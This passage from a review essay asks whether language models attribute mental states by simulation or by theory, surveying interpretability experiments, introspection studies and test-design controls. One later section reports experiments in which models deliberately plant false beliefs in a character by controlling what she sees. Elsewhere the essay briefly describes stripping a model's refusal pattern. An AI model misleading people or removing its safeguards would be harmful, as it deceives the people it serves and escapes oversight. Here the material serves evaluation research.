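The gains have a simpler explanation. When people write "let's put ourselves in her shoes", they usually go on to describe what she knows, wants and fears. A model trained on such writing will do the same, and the description then helps it choose an option. Someone applying a theory could write the same description. Shinoda and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge how well the traces explained the answers, and found that accuracy tended to rise more where the "shoes" traces were judged the better explanations. But a trace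 can explain an answer well and still describe the use of a theory.

### Noor's oat milk

A trace can read like a simulation no matter what calculation produces the answer. Aoki and Kawahara (2025), in *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs’ Theory of Mind*, therefore examined the internal representations of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both 80-layer models. They reasoned that if a model simulates a character, its representation of the character's situation should contain the representation it would have if it were in that situation itself.

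In one of their stories, from BigToM, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. The model has to choose which milk Noor believes is in the pitcher. The experiment works like this:

1. Aoki and Kawahara rewrite the story so that "you" are the barista. They leave out the swap and the sentence about not seeing it, because Noor knows nothing of either. The options become "I believe the milk pitcher contains oat milk" and the same for almond milk.
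2. They run the model on both versions and record its internal representation at one layer, just before it answers. For the "you" version they average two runs with the options in opposite orders, so that the average doesn't favour the letter "a" or "b".
3. Using about 160 such pairs, they fit a linear map, a grid of weights that turns the representation of Noor's story into an estimate of the representation of yours.
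4. They write another "you" version in which you watch the coworker make the swap, so that you believe the pitcher contains almond milk.
5. They take about 40 stories that they did not use to fit the map. In each, they alter the representation of Noor's story until the map turns it into something close to the representation of the version in which you saw the swap. Then they let the model finish and check whether its answer changes from oat to almond.
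6. As a control, they alter the representation towards the version without the swap, which should leave the answer at oat.

In step 5, they look for the representation *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖W*x′* − *y*‖² + α‖*x′* − *x*‖²

Here *x* is the original representation of Noor's story, W is the map, and *y* is the representation of the version in which you saw the swap. The first term measures how far the altered representation is from its target after mapping, and the second measures how far it has moved from the original. A large α keeps the change small, but if α is too large the answer stays the same. If α is too small, the model starts to produce words that aren't answers.

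Aoki and Kawahara subtract the share of answers that change in step 6 from the share that change in step 5. A result of 1 would mean that the alteration always changed the answer and the control never did. The largest differences were 0.23 in Llama (about nine of 40 stories) and 0.20 in Qwen (eight of 40), both at layer 75.

Each number is the best result from 176 combinations of layer and α. Most combinations had little or no effect, and some moved the result in the wrong direction, by as much as 0.10 in Llama and 0.12 in Qwen. Differences of four or five stories therefore mean little. Qwen's result looks more reliable than Llama's, since neighbouring values of α at the same layer gave between 0.15 and 0.17 for Qwen, but 0.05 and 0.12 for Llama.

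Even a reliable effect need not come from simulation, because Noor's story and the first "you" version have the same answer. Averaging over the order of the options removes information about which letter is correct, but the map may still have learned only to carry over "the answer is oat milk". Then step 5 would push the model towards "the answer is almond milk", which could change its choice even if it had worked out Noor's belief from a theory. The control doesn't rule this out, because the answer there is also oat milk.

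The effect also peaks very late. By layer 75 of 80, a model has probably mostly settled on an answer, so a similarity at that point is more likely to reflect the answer than the method. One could test this with a story without minds, such as one about a photograph of the pitcher. If representations from that story changed just as many answers about Noor, the shared content would explain the result.

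Aoki and Kawahara think simulation theory may explain part of what the models do, and they accept that the models may also use shortcuts. Their experiment improves on the prompting studies in one respect, because it compares a model's state when it reasons about Noor with its state when the story is about "you". Goldman requires similarity between such states as well as reuse.

Researchers can also alter a model's representations to improve its answers. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that adding a suitable pattern of numbers to these representations raised a model's accuracy on 1,000 BigToM questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Signs of emotional and creative processing increased, while signs of analysis decreased. BigToM questions normally offer two options, so 46.7% is no better than guessing. It may therefore be premature to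 call the change successful perspective-taking or to count it in favour of simulation.

### How a model keeps track of Bob and Carla

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what steps a model takes, without starting from either philosophical theory. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Both containers are opaque, and neither person sees what the other does. The researchers then ask the model what Carla believes the cup contains.

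Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B reaches "coffee" roughly as follows:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an order tag, a pattern of numbers that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer come first. Carla, the cup and coffee come second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the tags for Carla and the cup together with the tag for the drink.
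3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their tags to the end of the prompt. These copies work as a pointer. The model looks back for the word that has the same tags stored with it, finds "coffee", and fetches the tag "second drink".
4. It uses "second drink" as a new pointer, looks back again, and this time fetches the word "coffee" itself.

The model seems to find a piece of information by a label attached to it, without using the content of the information itself. Prakash and colleagues call this kind of search a lookback.

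Their best evidence comes from copying a representation from one story into another. In the second story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob fills the bottle with something else. The right answer about Carla's cup is now "tea", the first drink in that story. The researchers ran the model on the original story, stopped it at a layer between 34 and 52, and replaced the representation at the end of the prompt with the one from the second story. The model answered "beer".

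That answer is wrong for both stories, so the transplanted numbers can't have contained the name of a drink. They must have contained something like "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. When the researchers made the same replacement after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, because it had already retrieved the word by then. This also bears on Noor's oat milk, because Aoki and Kawahara's largest effect in a closely related model came at layer 75, well after layer 56, although their questions had a different format.

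Now suppose the question is what Bob believes the cup contains. He didn't see Carla fill it, so under the model's instructions the right answer is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer becomes "coffee". The model handles this with another tag, which it creates in the sentence about who can see whom and looks up when it reads the question. The lookup seems to fetch Carla's order tag, so the model can use what Carla did to answer a question about Bob. Prakash and colleagues are cautious about exactly what the model fetches, because stories with only two characters can't show this.

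To test the visibility tag, the researchers used a story in which one character can't see the other. They replaced the model's representation of the visibility sentence with the one from a story in which he can. At layers 10 to 23, this changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. At layers 24 to 31, it did so only if they also replaced the representations of the words in the question. This makes sense if the model is matching two copies of the same tag at that stage, because replacing only one copy leaves them mismatched.

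The researchers found similar mechanisms in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and evidence that the account extends to BigToM. They used only stories that the models answered correctly, so the experiments show how models succeed rather than why they fail. The restaurant stories test knowledge and ignorance rather than false belief, because Bob either knows what is in the cup or doesn't, and nobody is mistaken.

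### Theory, simulation or bookkeeping?

Most of this mechanism simply keeps track of information. The four steps would work equally well for answering what Carla put in the cup, a question that has nothing to do with her mind. Earlier researchers had found similar tags in models that were only tracking objects and their properties.

The visibility tag is a better candidate for a piece of theory. It is a single state behind every answer about who saw what, so it roughly meets Evans and Davies's standard for tacit knowledge of the principle that people know what they see others do. But one principle isn't a theory, and as far as these experiments show, the tag doesn't connect what Bob saw with what he wants, what he will do, or whether the contents of the cup will surprise him. The rule that people look for objects where they last saw them has the same limitation.

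A researcher looking for simulation would check whether the model handles another person's beliefs the same way it handles its own information about the world. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) come close to testing this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They told models that Anna believes a cup is blue although it is really red, then asked either what colour Anna thinks the cup is or what colour it really is.

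Steele and colleagues found that the models represent believed and real colours in the same format. A small alteration they had fitted to change the answer about Anna's belief changed the answer about reality almost as strongly. A different part of the representation, at the end of the question, selects which of the two colours the model gives. Removing the part that selects the believed colour reduced OLMo 2's accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to zero.

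A simulation theorist might find this encouraging, because a store that holds "blue" without marking it as anyone's belief looks like a simulator's pretend belief, which is about the cup rather than about Anna. But in one of the models, a simple statistical rule could perfectly distinguish believed colours from real ones using the numbers at the colour word. So that model does mark the difference there, even if not in the part that controls the answer.

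A common format for colours also doesn't imply a common decision mechanism. Someone can write her own appointments and her sister's in the same diary without simulating her sister. These experiments can't show whether a model reuses its decision mechanism, because they don't require the model to predict what Anna will choose.

Another result from Steele and colleagues fits the idea that the models apply a principle about seeing. In some stories, two people paint the same object in different colours, and the text says only which of them the observer saw. Switching which painter she saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. When the story stated her belief directly, adding a sentence about what she saw did not change the model's answer. So the models have a separate step for inferring what someone believes from what they saw, and they skip it when the text states the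 belief.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report evidence that at first seems to count against reuse. An AI system designed and ran the experiments. It told Pythia-1B, a small model, that someone held a false belief, for instance that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles rather than New Jersey. It then asked about either the belief or the fact, and disabled some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Disabling one head cut accuracy on beliefs from 86% to 34% but left accuracy on facts at 71%. Disabling three others cut accuracy on facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%.

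If the model used the same machinery to work out what James believes and to settle facts for itself, one would expect damage to that machinery to affect both. But the prompt states what James believes, so the model only has to copy "Los Angeles". Damage to the model's ability to copy tells us little about how it would work out a belief that nobody had stated.

### Does understanding others depend on the self?

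Goldman's account of mindreading includes an introspection step, which implies that a system that can't read its own mental states should have trouble reading those of others. Ackerman's results count against this prediction for language models.

Developers train chat models not to claim that they are conscious or have feelings. In people, attributing mental states to oneself is part of theory of mind, so this training might also damage a model's ability to understand others. Kim, Street and colleagues tested this possibility in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), using three small models, Llama-3-8B and two versions of Gemma 2. To see how the models would behave without their safety training, they removed the pattern in the internal representation that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The models then attributed much more of a mind to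 themselves, but their scores on three tests of theory of mind did not change significantly.

A follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), also added a pattern that makes a model more likely to say it is conscious. The table gives the models' average ratings, from 0 to 10, of how much of a mind various things have.

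| Whose mind | Unaltered models | Refusal pattern removed | Consciousness pattern added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

Neither alteration significantly affected performance on theory-of-mind tests. With the refusal pattern removed, for example, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on one test and rose by 0.2 on another. So a model's answers about whether it has a mind can change a great deal without affecting how well it identifies what characters in a story think.

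This is weaker evidence against Goldman than it seems, because his simulator only needs to recognise that it has just made a decision or felt something like fear, and it could do so while denying that it is conscious. In every condition, the models also gave themselves about the same score as they gave chatbots in general, so they may have been stating a view about chatbots rather than about themselves.

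The independence may also be a product of recent training. Kim and colleagues say that when they began the study, every model they examined did worse on theory of mind when researchers suppressed its claims to be conscious. This changed in newer versions. The earlier link could have had many causes, but it means the later results don't show that the two abilities are separate in every language model.

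Experiments on introspection test Goldman's step more directly. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised the main method in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). A researcher records how a model's representation changes when it processes a concept such as bread. The researcher then adds that change to the model's representation in an unrelated conversation and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models have a limited ability to notice such thoughts. VentureBeat reports a success rate of about 20% for Anthropic's Claude.

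In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer they altered, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. It never reported an injection in 30 runs without one. When it named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" three times out of four, whatever the researchers had injected. They conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but then mostly guess what it was.

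Some of the successes are doubtful too. At many layers, the models said yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. At one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29% of runs that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it has some real ability to detect them.

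Goldman's simulator would need more than this, because it could notice that something is odd without knowing what to attribute to Maya. An injected pattern is an artificial disturbance, though, and a model might be better at reading its ordinary states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on ordinary states. A model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to draw on information that its behaviour alone doesn't provide. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

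If language models attributed mental states to others by first introspecting on their own, they should be at least as good at introspection as at false-belief stories. So far they appear to be much worse, so Goldman's version of simulation theory is unlikely to explain how they attribute mental states. This doesn't count against Gordon's version, which doesn't require introspection.

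## How should a test of mental-state attribution be designed?

Before choosing stories and questions, a tester has to decide what a good score should show. It might show that a system's answers are right, that they match people's answers, or that the system produces them in a particular way. The same result can meet one of these aims but not another.

Whether GPT-5's answers about the violin, which showed no curse of knowledge, count as a success depends on the purpose of the test. For a developer who wants right answers, GPT-5 did better than people. For a social scientist who wants to use the model in place of human participants, it failed, because its estimates for the blue container differed from people's by at least 29 percentage points. For someone who wants to know how the model reached its answers, the result is consistent with several methods.

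### Right answers, human answers or human methods

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind largely because some compare the models' answers with people's and others compare the methods. In their multiplication analogy, a program that looks up every product in a stored table gives the same answers as people without multiplying as people do. When it gets one wrong, its developers can raise its score by adding the right answer to the table, but the program never learns to multiply. Hu and colleagues worry that commercial models' scores on published tests rise in this way, and they recommend testing models whose weights are public and therefore stay fixed.

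Hu and colleagues would rather compare how machines and people reach their answers, because nobody can write a test for every behaviour that depends on understanding minds. But that comparison needs an agreed account of how people understand minds, which the evidence from people hasn't produced. Hu and colleagues list inverse planning and simulation as rival proposals and don't choose between them. A tester can avoid this problem by asking how the machine produces its answers and what errors follow, whether or not people do the same.

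Even aiming for right answers is ambiguous, because a system can describe another agent correctly and then fail to use the description when it acts. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict someone's behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to that person functional theory of mind. They had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so always making the winning reply would average 1 point a round, and choosing at random would average 0.

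| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Points lost per round, compared with perfect play | Points it would have lost by acting on its own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion distilled version | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted almost every time that the opponent would play rock again, but still played about as badly as someone choosing at random. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason before answering, played very well against an opponent whose moves it often failed to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this mismatch between prediction and play the knowing-doing gap. These are old models, and the newest ones would presumably beat an opponent that never changes its move. But each model did well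 at one task and badly at the other, so a tester interested in one ability shouldn't measure the other instead.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the game. The simple program learns which moves have earned rewards and has no concept of an opponent who wants or believes anything, yet it lost almost nothing. Adapting to someone doesn't always require attributing a mental state to them. Riemer and colleagues can accept this, because they define the ability being tested by the problem it solves. A tester interested in attribution needs a partner whose behaviour depends on the partner's own beliefs, so that learning from rewards alone isn't enough.

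Tests that let a system act are still uncommon. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists 42 benchmarks, only five of which have several agents working together or competing. Most of the others consist of questions about a text or a picture.

### The minimum controls

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, examined the classic tests for people and concluded that most of them don't require the participant to represent anyone else's mental state. They proposed two criteria for a better test, which Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, apply to language models:

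- **Non-merging.** The right answer must depend on keeping one's own mental state apart from the other person's. A language model usually reads the whole story, so this fails whenever the character knows everything the model does.
- **Mentalizing.** A simpler process must not be enough for the right answer. The rule "say the first place in the story" is enough for the original Sally-Anne task.

A test can be designed around these criteria and still fail to meet them. In one of Lombardi and Lenci's scenes, a speaker asks "Can you open the window?" when the window's handle is broken. Lombardi and Lenci vary who knows this and ask GPT-4o mini what the listener will do. If only the listener knows, she should say that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. If both know, but neither has been told what the other knows, the listener should again say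 that it won't open.

In all of these versions, the model can find the right answer using only what the listener knows about the handle. The speaker's belief matters only in a further version, where the speaker and listener each know that the other knows about the handle. The question then can't be a request, so the listener should take it literally, as asking whether the window will open despite the handle. A tester can check for this problem by changing the other person's belief while keeping everything else the same. If the right answer doesn't change, the item doesn't test whether the system detected the belief.

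True-belief controls make this change, and they should make up half of the items in any test of false belief. A third hiding place is also easy to add.

#### Matched questions without minds

A model may fail a question about belief only because the story is long or its events are hard to follow. To find out, the tester needs a question of the same difficulty that doesn't involve a mind. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, built a program called StorySim that writes such questions. In its stories, people move between rooms and see one another only when they are in the same room. Each story of 100 events comes with three questions:

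1. Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?
2. When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go next?
3. The same as the second question, but in a version of the story about objects that someone moves around.

Every model compared on these questions did much worse on the one about thoughts. GPT-5.4 scored only nine percentage points higher on it than the much older GPT-4. Most models did about as well on the question about people as on the one about objects, so the difficulty didn't come from having people in the story.

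The match isn't perfect, however, because the second question specifies which event to look for, while the first requires the model to work out that the meeting matters. Some of the gap may therefore come from searching the story rather than from reasoning about minds. A closer match could be based on the outdated-photograph task that psychologists give to children. The story could replace Bob with a camera that moves from room to room, and the question could be where its last recording of Alice shows her going. The model would have to find the same event and ignore the same later ones, but it wouldn't have to attribute a belief to anyone.

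#### New stories, and what is hard about them

Getachew and Saparov also show why a test needs stories that no model has read. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100% on a five-event story with the structure of Sally-Anne, but 75% and 87% on randomly generated stories of the same length. Twelve students who had never seen the task averaged 96% on StorySim's questions, so the stories aren't unreasonably hard.

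A newly written story can still contain familiar regularities. Hu and colleagues describe a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model can predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. The tester can expose this with a second version in which Sally moves the fork from the bedroom to the kitchen.

Making a story harder can also make it test abilities other than attributing mental states. In the story about Sam and the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", models correctly say that she will expect chocolate. When researchers made the bag transparent, several models gave the same answer, which was now wrong. Many people took this as proof that the models didn't understand belief, which it isn't, because the new version also requires the reader to work out what transparency lets someone see. A later experiment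 found that people do worse on such versions too, though not as badly as the models. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each extra requirement separately, for instance by asking whether the contents of a transparent bag are visible, and measuring how well people do instead of assuming that they get everything right.

A written description of a scene can give away the answer. In one published item, a hard drive holds audio files "yet, confusingly" is labeled "video files". The word "confusingly" lets a reader guess that someone is about to be confused, a hint that a child watching a puppet show doesn't get.

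The wording of a question can also give the model too much help. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide attribution into two steps: deciding whether the situation calls for thinking about minds, and then drawing the right inference. A question such as "Where does Sally think the marble is?" removes the need for the first step. The story about the mouldy crisps shows why that step matters, since models that could say what Mary knew often ignored it when they predicted what she would do. A test should therefore include questions about action that don't mention thoughts. It should also include several kinds of question about the same belief. *FANToM* (2023), a benchmark of conversations that some participants join late or leave early, did this, and according to Riemer and colleagues the models did poorly when several types of question called for the same reasoning.

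#### Wrong answers that identify the error

If each wrong option in a test corresponds to a particular mistake, the wrong answers are evidence of what went wrong, which a score alone doesn't show. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) designed such a game in *Beyond Sally-Anne*. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they have to pick the same word without communicating.

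Suppose one player is a baker and the other an astronomer, and the words are "dough", "telescope", "timer" and "water". The baker knows that her partner is an astronomer. The astronomer doesn't know what the baker does, but he knows that she knows his job. Both should pick "telescope", because it is the one word that stands out for him and she can expect him to choose it. If the baker picks "dough", she has made an egocentric error. If she picks "timer", which relates to both jobs, she has probably forgotten that the astronomer doesn't know hers. If neither player knows the other's job, both should pick "water", a common word unrelated to either job.

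Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always coordinated on the expected word when one or both players knew the other's job. When neither knew, most models failed in most games, usually because at least one player chose the word for its own profession. So this game still produces egocentric errors that a familiar false-belief story no longer produces. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists and judged the reasoning traces. It may have done best partly because the associations in the lists were its own.

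### Measuring leakage

The controls described so far help a tester trust a score. Two further designs are meant to show how the system arrives at its answers about other people, by changing something about the system and checking whether those answers change too.

The first changes the information the system has. The version below is a proposal, but researchers have published two experiments close to it. Suppose a key is in one of five drawers, and neither the model nor a woman called Nadia has any information about which one. The tester asks the model for the probability that the key is in the third drawer, and then for the probability Nadia would give. Both answers should be about 0.20. In a fresh run, the tester adds that a cleaner thinks she saw the key in the third drawer, and that Nadia hasn't heard this. Then the tester asks both questions again.

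Leakage is the change in the answer the model attributes to Nadia, divided by the change in the model's own answer:

leakage = (attributed after − attributed before) / (own after − own before)

If the model's own answer rises from 0.20 to 0.80, and the answer it attributes to Nadia rises from 0.20 to 0.35, leakage is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. The attributed answer has moved a quarter as far as the model's own. Dividing by the model's own change matters because a model that puts little weight on what the cleaner says will change its own answer only slightly. If its own answer had risen only to 0.35, the same 0.15 rise in Nadia's would give a leakage of 1, meaning that the model had treated her as if she had heard everything.

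The leakage ratio is unreliable when the model's own answer hardly changes. If that answer rises from 0.20 to 0.24 and Nadia's from 0.20 to 0.22, leakage is 0.50, but an error of 0.02 in Nadia's figure could make it 0 or 1. The tester should therefore use facts that change the model's own answer substantially, and average over many stories. The tester should also ask each question in a separate run, so that the model's first answer doesn't influence its second.

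A matched story in which Nadia *has* heard the cleaner is just as important. In this story her answer should rise with the model's, giving a ratio of 1. Without this control, a model that always treats other people as uninformed would get a perfect score. The ratio can also be negative. If Nadia's answer falls from 0.20 to 0.10 when only the model is given the news, leakage is about −0.17, and the model is treating her as mistaken rather than uninformed.

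#### The character who doesn't speak Spanish

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) measures leakage in what a model says when it plays a character. In one scene, the character doesn't understand Spanish and overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said. The model has read and understood the Spanish, but the character shouldn't know what it means.

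Each scene is paired with another that differs only in which object is hidden and where. Zhang counts how often replies mention the fact from their own scene and subtracts how often they mention the fact from the paired scene. A guess is equally likely to match either fact, so the subtraction removes the effect of guessing and leaves information that the model took from the text. In control scenes, the character has a working translator or speaks Spanish, which checks that the model will mention the fact when she is in a position to know it.

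| Model | Character can't understand the language | Character can't hear the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 smaller open models | 66.7 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The numbers are percentage points above guessing. Zhang asked the smaller models a wider range of questions than the other models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol also passed on permitted information in at least 99% of the control scenes, so they weren't just withholding everything. When asked directly whether the character understood the language, most of the models that leaked answered correctly that the character didn't. In scenes where the smaller models answered that question correctly, the leak was 68.4 points, no smaller than before.

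The smaller models leaked nearly as much when Zhang asked them to write the character's line as the scene's author, without playing her. An author knows everything in the story, and fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader. The models may therefore have been continuing a familiar kind of text, rather than simulating the character and failing to quarantine their own knowledge.

A low leakage score can also depend on the prompt's layout. Gemma-4-31B's leakage of unheard speech rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only how the prompt set out the state of the scene. Several such changes together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage from 0 to 21 points, while GPT-6 Sol's stayed at 0. A tester should measure leakage in several formats and report the worst result as well as the average.

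#### Leaking preferences

A reader's own preferences, like its own knowledge, can influence what it attributes to someone else. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate job offers and supply contracts, each with five issues to settle. Each side had a private sheet showing how many points each issue was worth to it. The researchers then gave the fixed transcripts to a model acting as an outside reader, which had its own points sheet, and asked it which issue mattered most to one of the negotiators.

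The transcript was the same every time, so the reader's own sheet should have made no difference. But the reader identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its sheet matched her priorities and 51.6% of the time when its sheet reversed them. Rewriting her messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing her as senior or junior didn't change it. These results come from one reader model, so other models may behave differently.

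A system that projects its own preferences onto test characters looks more perceptive when the characters share those preferences. Cong Li and colleagues recommend scoring a system separately on people whose preferences agree with its own and people whose preferences conflict with them.

#### Why zero leakage doesn't refute simulation

Zero leakage may mean only that quarantine worked, and simulation theory doesn't predict how often quarantine fails. The result is evidence against poor quarantine and against an egocentric default like Leslie's in the situations tested.

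A high number doesn't establish simulation either, because such a default or an author's habits can produce it. Leakage tests simulation theory only if the theory's defenders commit to a prediction in advance. They might predict that a model will leak a fact it has just used in its own calculation more than one it has merely read. Equal leakage would then count against that version of the theory. Even without such a prediction, the number is useful to a developer who needs to know how much a system's private information distorts its judgments about other people.

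### Installing a quirk

The other design is a proposal rather than a published experiment. It expands the earlier example of training a system to prefer the left-hand option into a full procedure.

1. Choose a habit with no counterpart in people, such as taking whichever of two equally good options comes later in the alphabet. Offered lemon or mango ice cream at the same price, the system will take mango.
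2. Before any training, record the system's own choices, its predictions about strangers and its answers to factual questions about what people prefer.
3. Train one copy to take the later option and another copy to take the earlier one. The training examples contain only the system's own choices and never mention anyone else's.
4. Ask both copies to choose for themselves and to predict a stranger's choice, in wording that is as similar as possible.
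5. Ask them also about something that involves no choice, such as which of two flavours a broken machine will release.

Two copies serve the same purpose as Zhang's twin scenes. Any general effect of further training should appear in both copies and cancel out when the tester compares them. Suppose the first copy takes the later option 90% of the time and the second 10%, a difference of 0.80. If the first predicts that a stranger will take it 62% of the time and the second predicts 46%, the difference is 0.16, and the transfer is 0.16/0.80 = 0.20. If their answers about the broken machine also differ by 0.16, training has probably just made each copy favor one word over the other, whether or not the question is about a person.

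With a language model, there is a serious risk that training also changes what the model has learned about people, because human writers made most of the first-person choices in its training text. A model trained to write "I'll take the mango" may then predict that everyone who writes in the first person will choose the mango.

The factual questions in step 2 only partly check this. Theory theorists say the theory is tacit, so a system's answers to explicit questions may not reveal what guides its predictions.

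The tester could also train in the other direction, by teaching a third copy that strangers take the later option, without training its own choices, and seeing whether those choices change. If the system used one store of knowledge for both choices and predictions, learning about other people should change its own choices, just as training its choices changes its predictions. If training its choices changes its predictions but learning about other people leaves its choices unchanged, reuse of the decision mechanism is the better explanation.

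*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests part of this reverse path, using a prompt instead of training. The prompt describes to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which have the same value although people prefer one of them. The experiment tests whether each model then prefers that currency too, and whether it still does when the preference costs it money. If models pick up preferences this way, a tester can't assume that telling a model about people's preferences leaves its own choices unchanged.

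A lack of transfer would also be hard to interpret, because Goldman's kind of simulator could correct for an odd habit it had noticed in itself. The tester should therefore ask whether the model can report the habit. If it can't, and still doesn't project the habit onto strangers, simulation becomes a much less likely explanation, at least for choices of this kind. Researchers with access to the model's internal representations could also check whether changing the state behind its own choice changes its prediction about strangers.

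### Choosing a test for a purpose

Few people who buy or build a system need all of this. A system that only tells a manager what a client probably wants needs to predict well, since the manager will decide what to do, but a system that acts on its own also has to adapt.

For manipulation, the relevant ability is producing beliefs in other people. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally-Anne task to measure this ability. They give the model a belief to produce in Sally, instead of asking what she believes. For example, the goal might be for Sally to think the marble is still in the basket when it is in the box. The model can't talk to her, so it has to control what she sees by sending people in and out of rooms and moving objects.

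GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of these tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than a group of 40 people, although the setting affected its success more than theirs. The comparison is loose because the people used a click-and-drag screen and had first passed two simple tasks.

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into ordinary questions about a story in which the goal had already been reached. For false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times as high on the questions as on the tasks, so the questions alone would have greatly overstated its ability to mislead. GPT-5 did about equally well on both, so the questions would have given a fair estimate of its ability.

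All six models were better at giving someone a true belief than a false one. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for safety, but it seems a weak one, because giving someone a false belief takes more planning. The model must arrange for her to miss something, and people found this harder too. The result also shows only what the models can do, not whether they would mislead someone without being told to. Testing that requires a task in which misleading someone is the easiest way to reach some other goal.

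| Purpose | What counts as success | Suitable test | Main thing to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | The system finds what a student is missing, and the student learns it | Rank exercises by difficulty and compare the ranking with real students' results. Then let the system choose the next explanation and test the student | The system's own knowledge of the answer, using the leakage ratio with and without the answer sheet |
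| Negotiation | The system finds out what the other side wants and uses it in the deal | Swap the system's own points sheet, as Cong Li and colleagues did, and compare its deals with the best ones possible | Separate scores for partners who want the same things and partners who don't |
| Modelling human subjects | Its answers match people's, including their mistakes | Compare the whole spread of answers with new data from people | Published findings, which a model may recite |
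| Detecting manipulation | The tester learns whether the system can plant a false belief, and whether it does so without an instruction | The tasks of Slater and colleagues, plus tasks in which deception is only a convenient means | True-belief goals of equal difficulty, and people doing the same tasks |

The negotiation row needs both measurements because a conversation can be pleasant and still end in a bad deal. The models that Cong Li and colleagues tested reached agreement 96.2% of the time. On one issue in each negotiation, both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice this. The models still failed to agree on that outcome in 76.6% of their deals, about as often as if they had picked at random from the deals acceptable to both sides.

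A test of how well a model predicts human subjects' answers must use new data, because the model may make its predictions by recalling published results, as GPT-5 did with the violin.

### Does the method matter to a practical tester?

Apperly doubted that the contrast between simulation and theory helps psychologists design experiments, and nothing in the table requires a tester to decide between the two. Riemer and colleagues go further, arguing that if a system predicts other agents well, it makes no practical difference whether it contains a model of their minds. They add that, in reinforcement learning at least, systems without such a model can in principle produce any behaviour that systems with one can.

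That is true of what the systems could do, but a tester deals with systems that have learned from limited examples and may fail in different places. A company that can watch how thousands of students respond to its tutor can measure the failures directly and ignore the method. Someone who has to approve the tutor before any student uses it must generalise from a few hundred test items, and needs some reason to expect that the tutor will help students unlike those in the test equally well. This is the strongest argument for Hu and colleagues' interest in methods.

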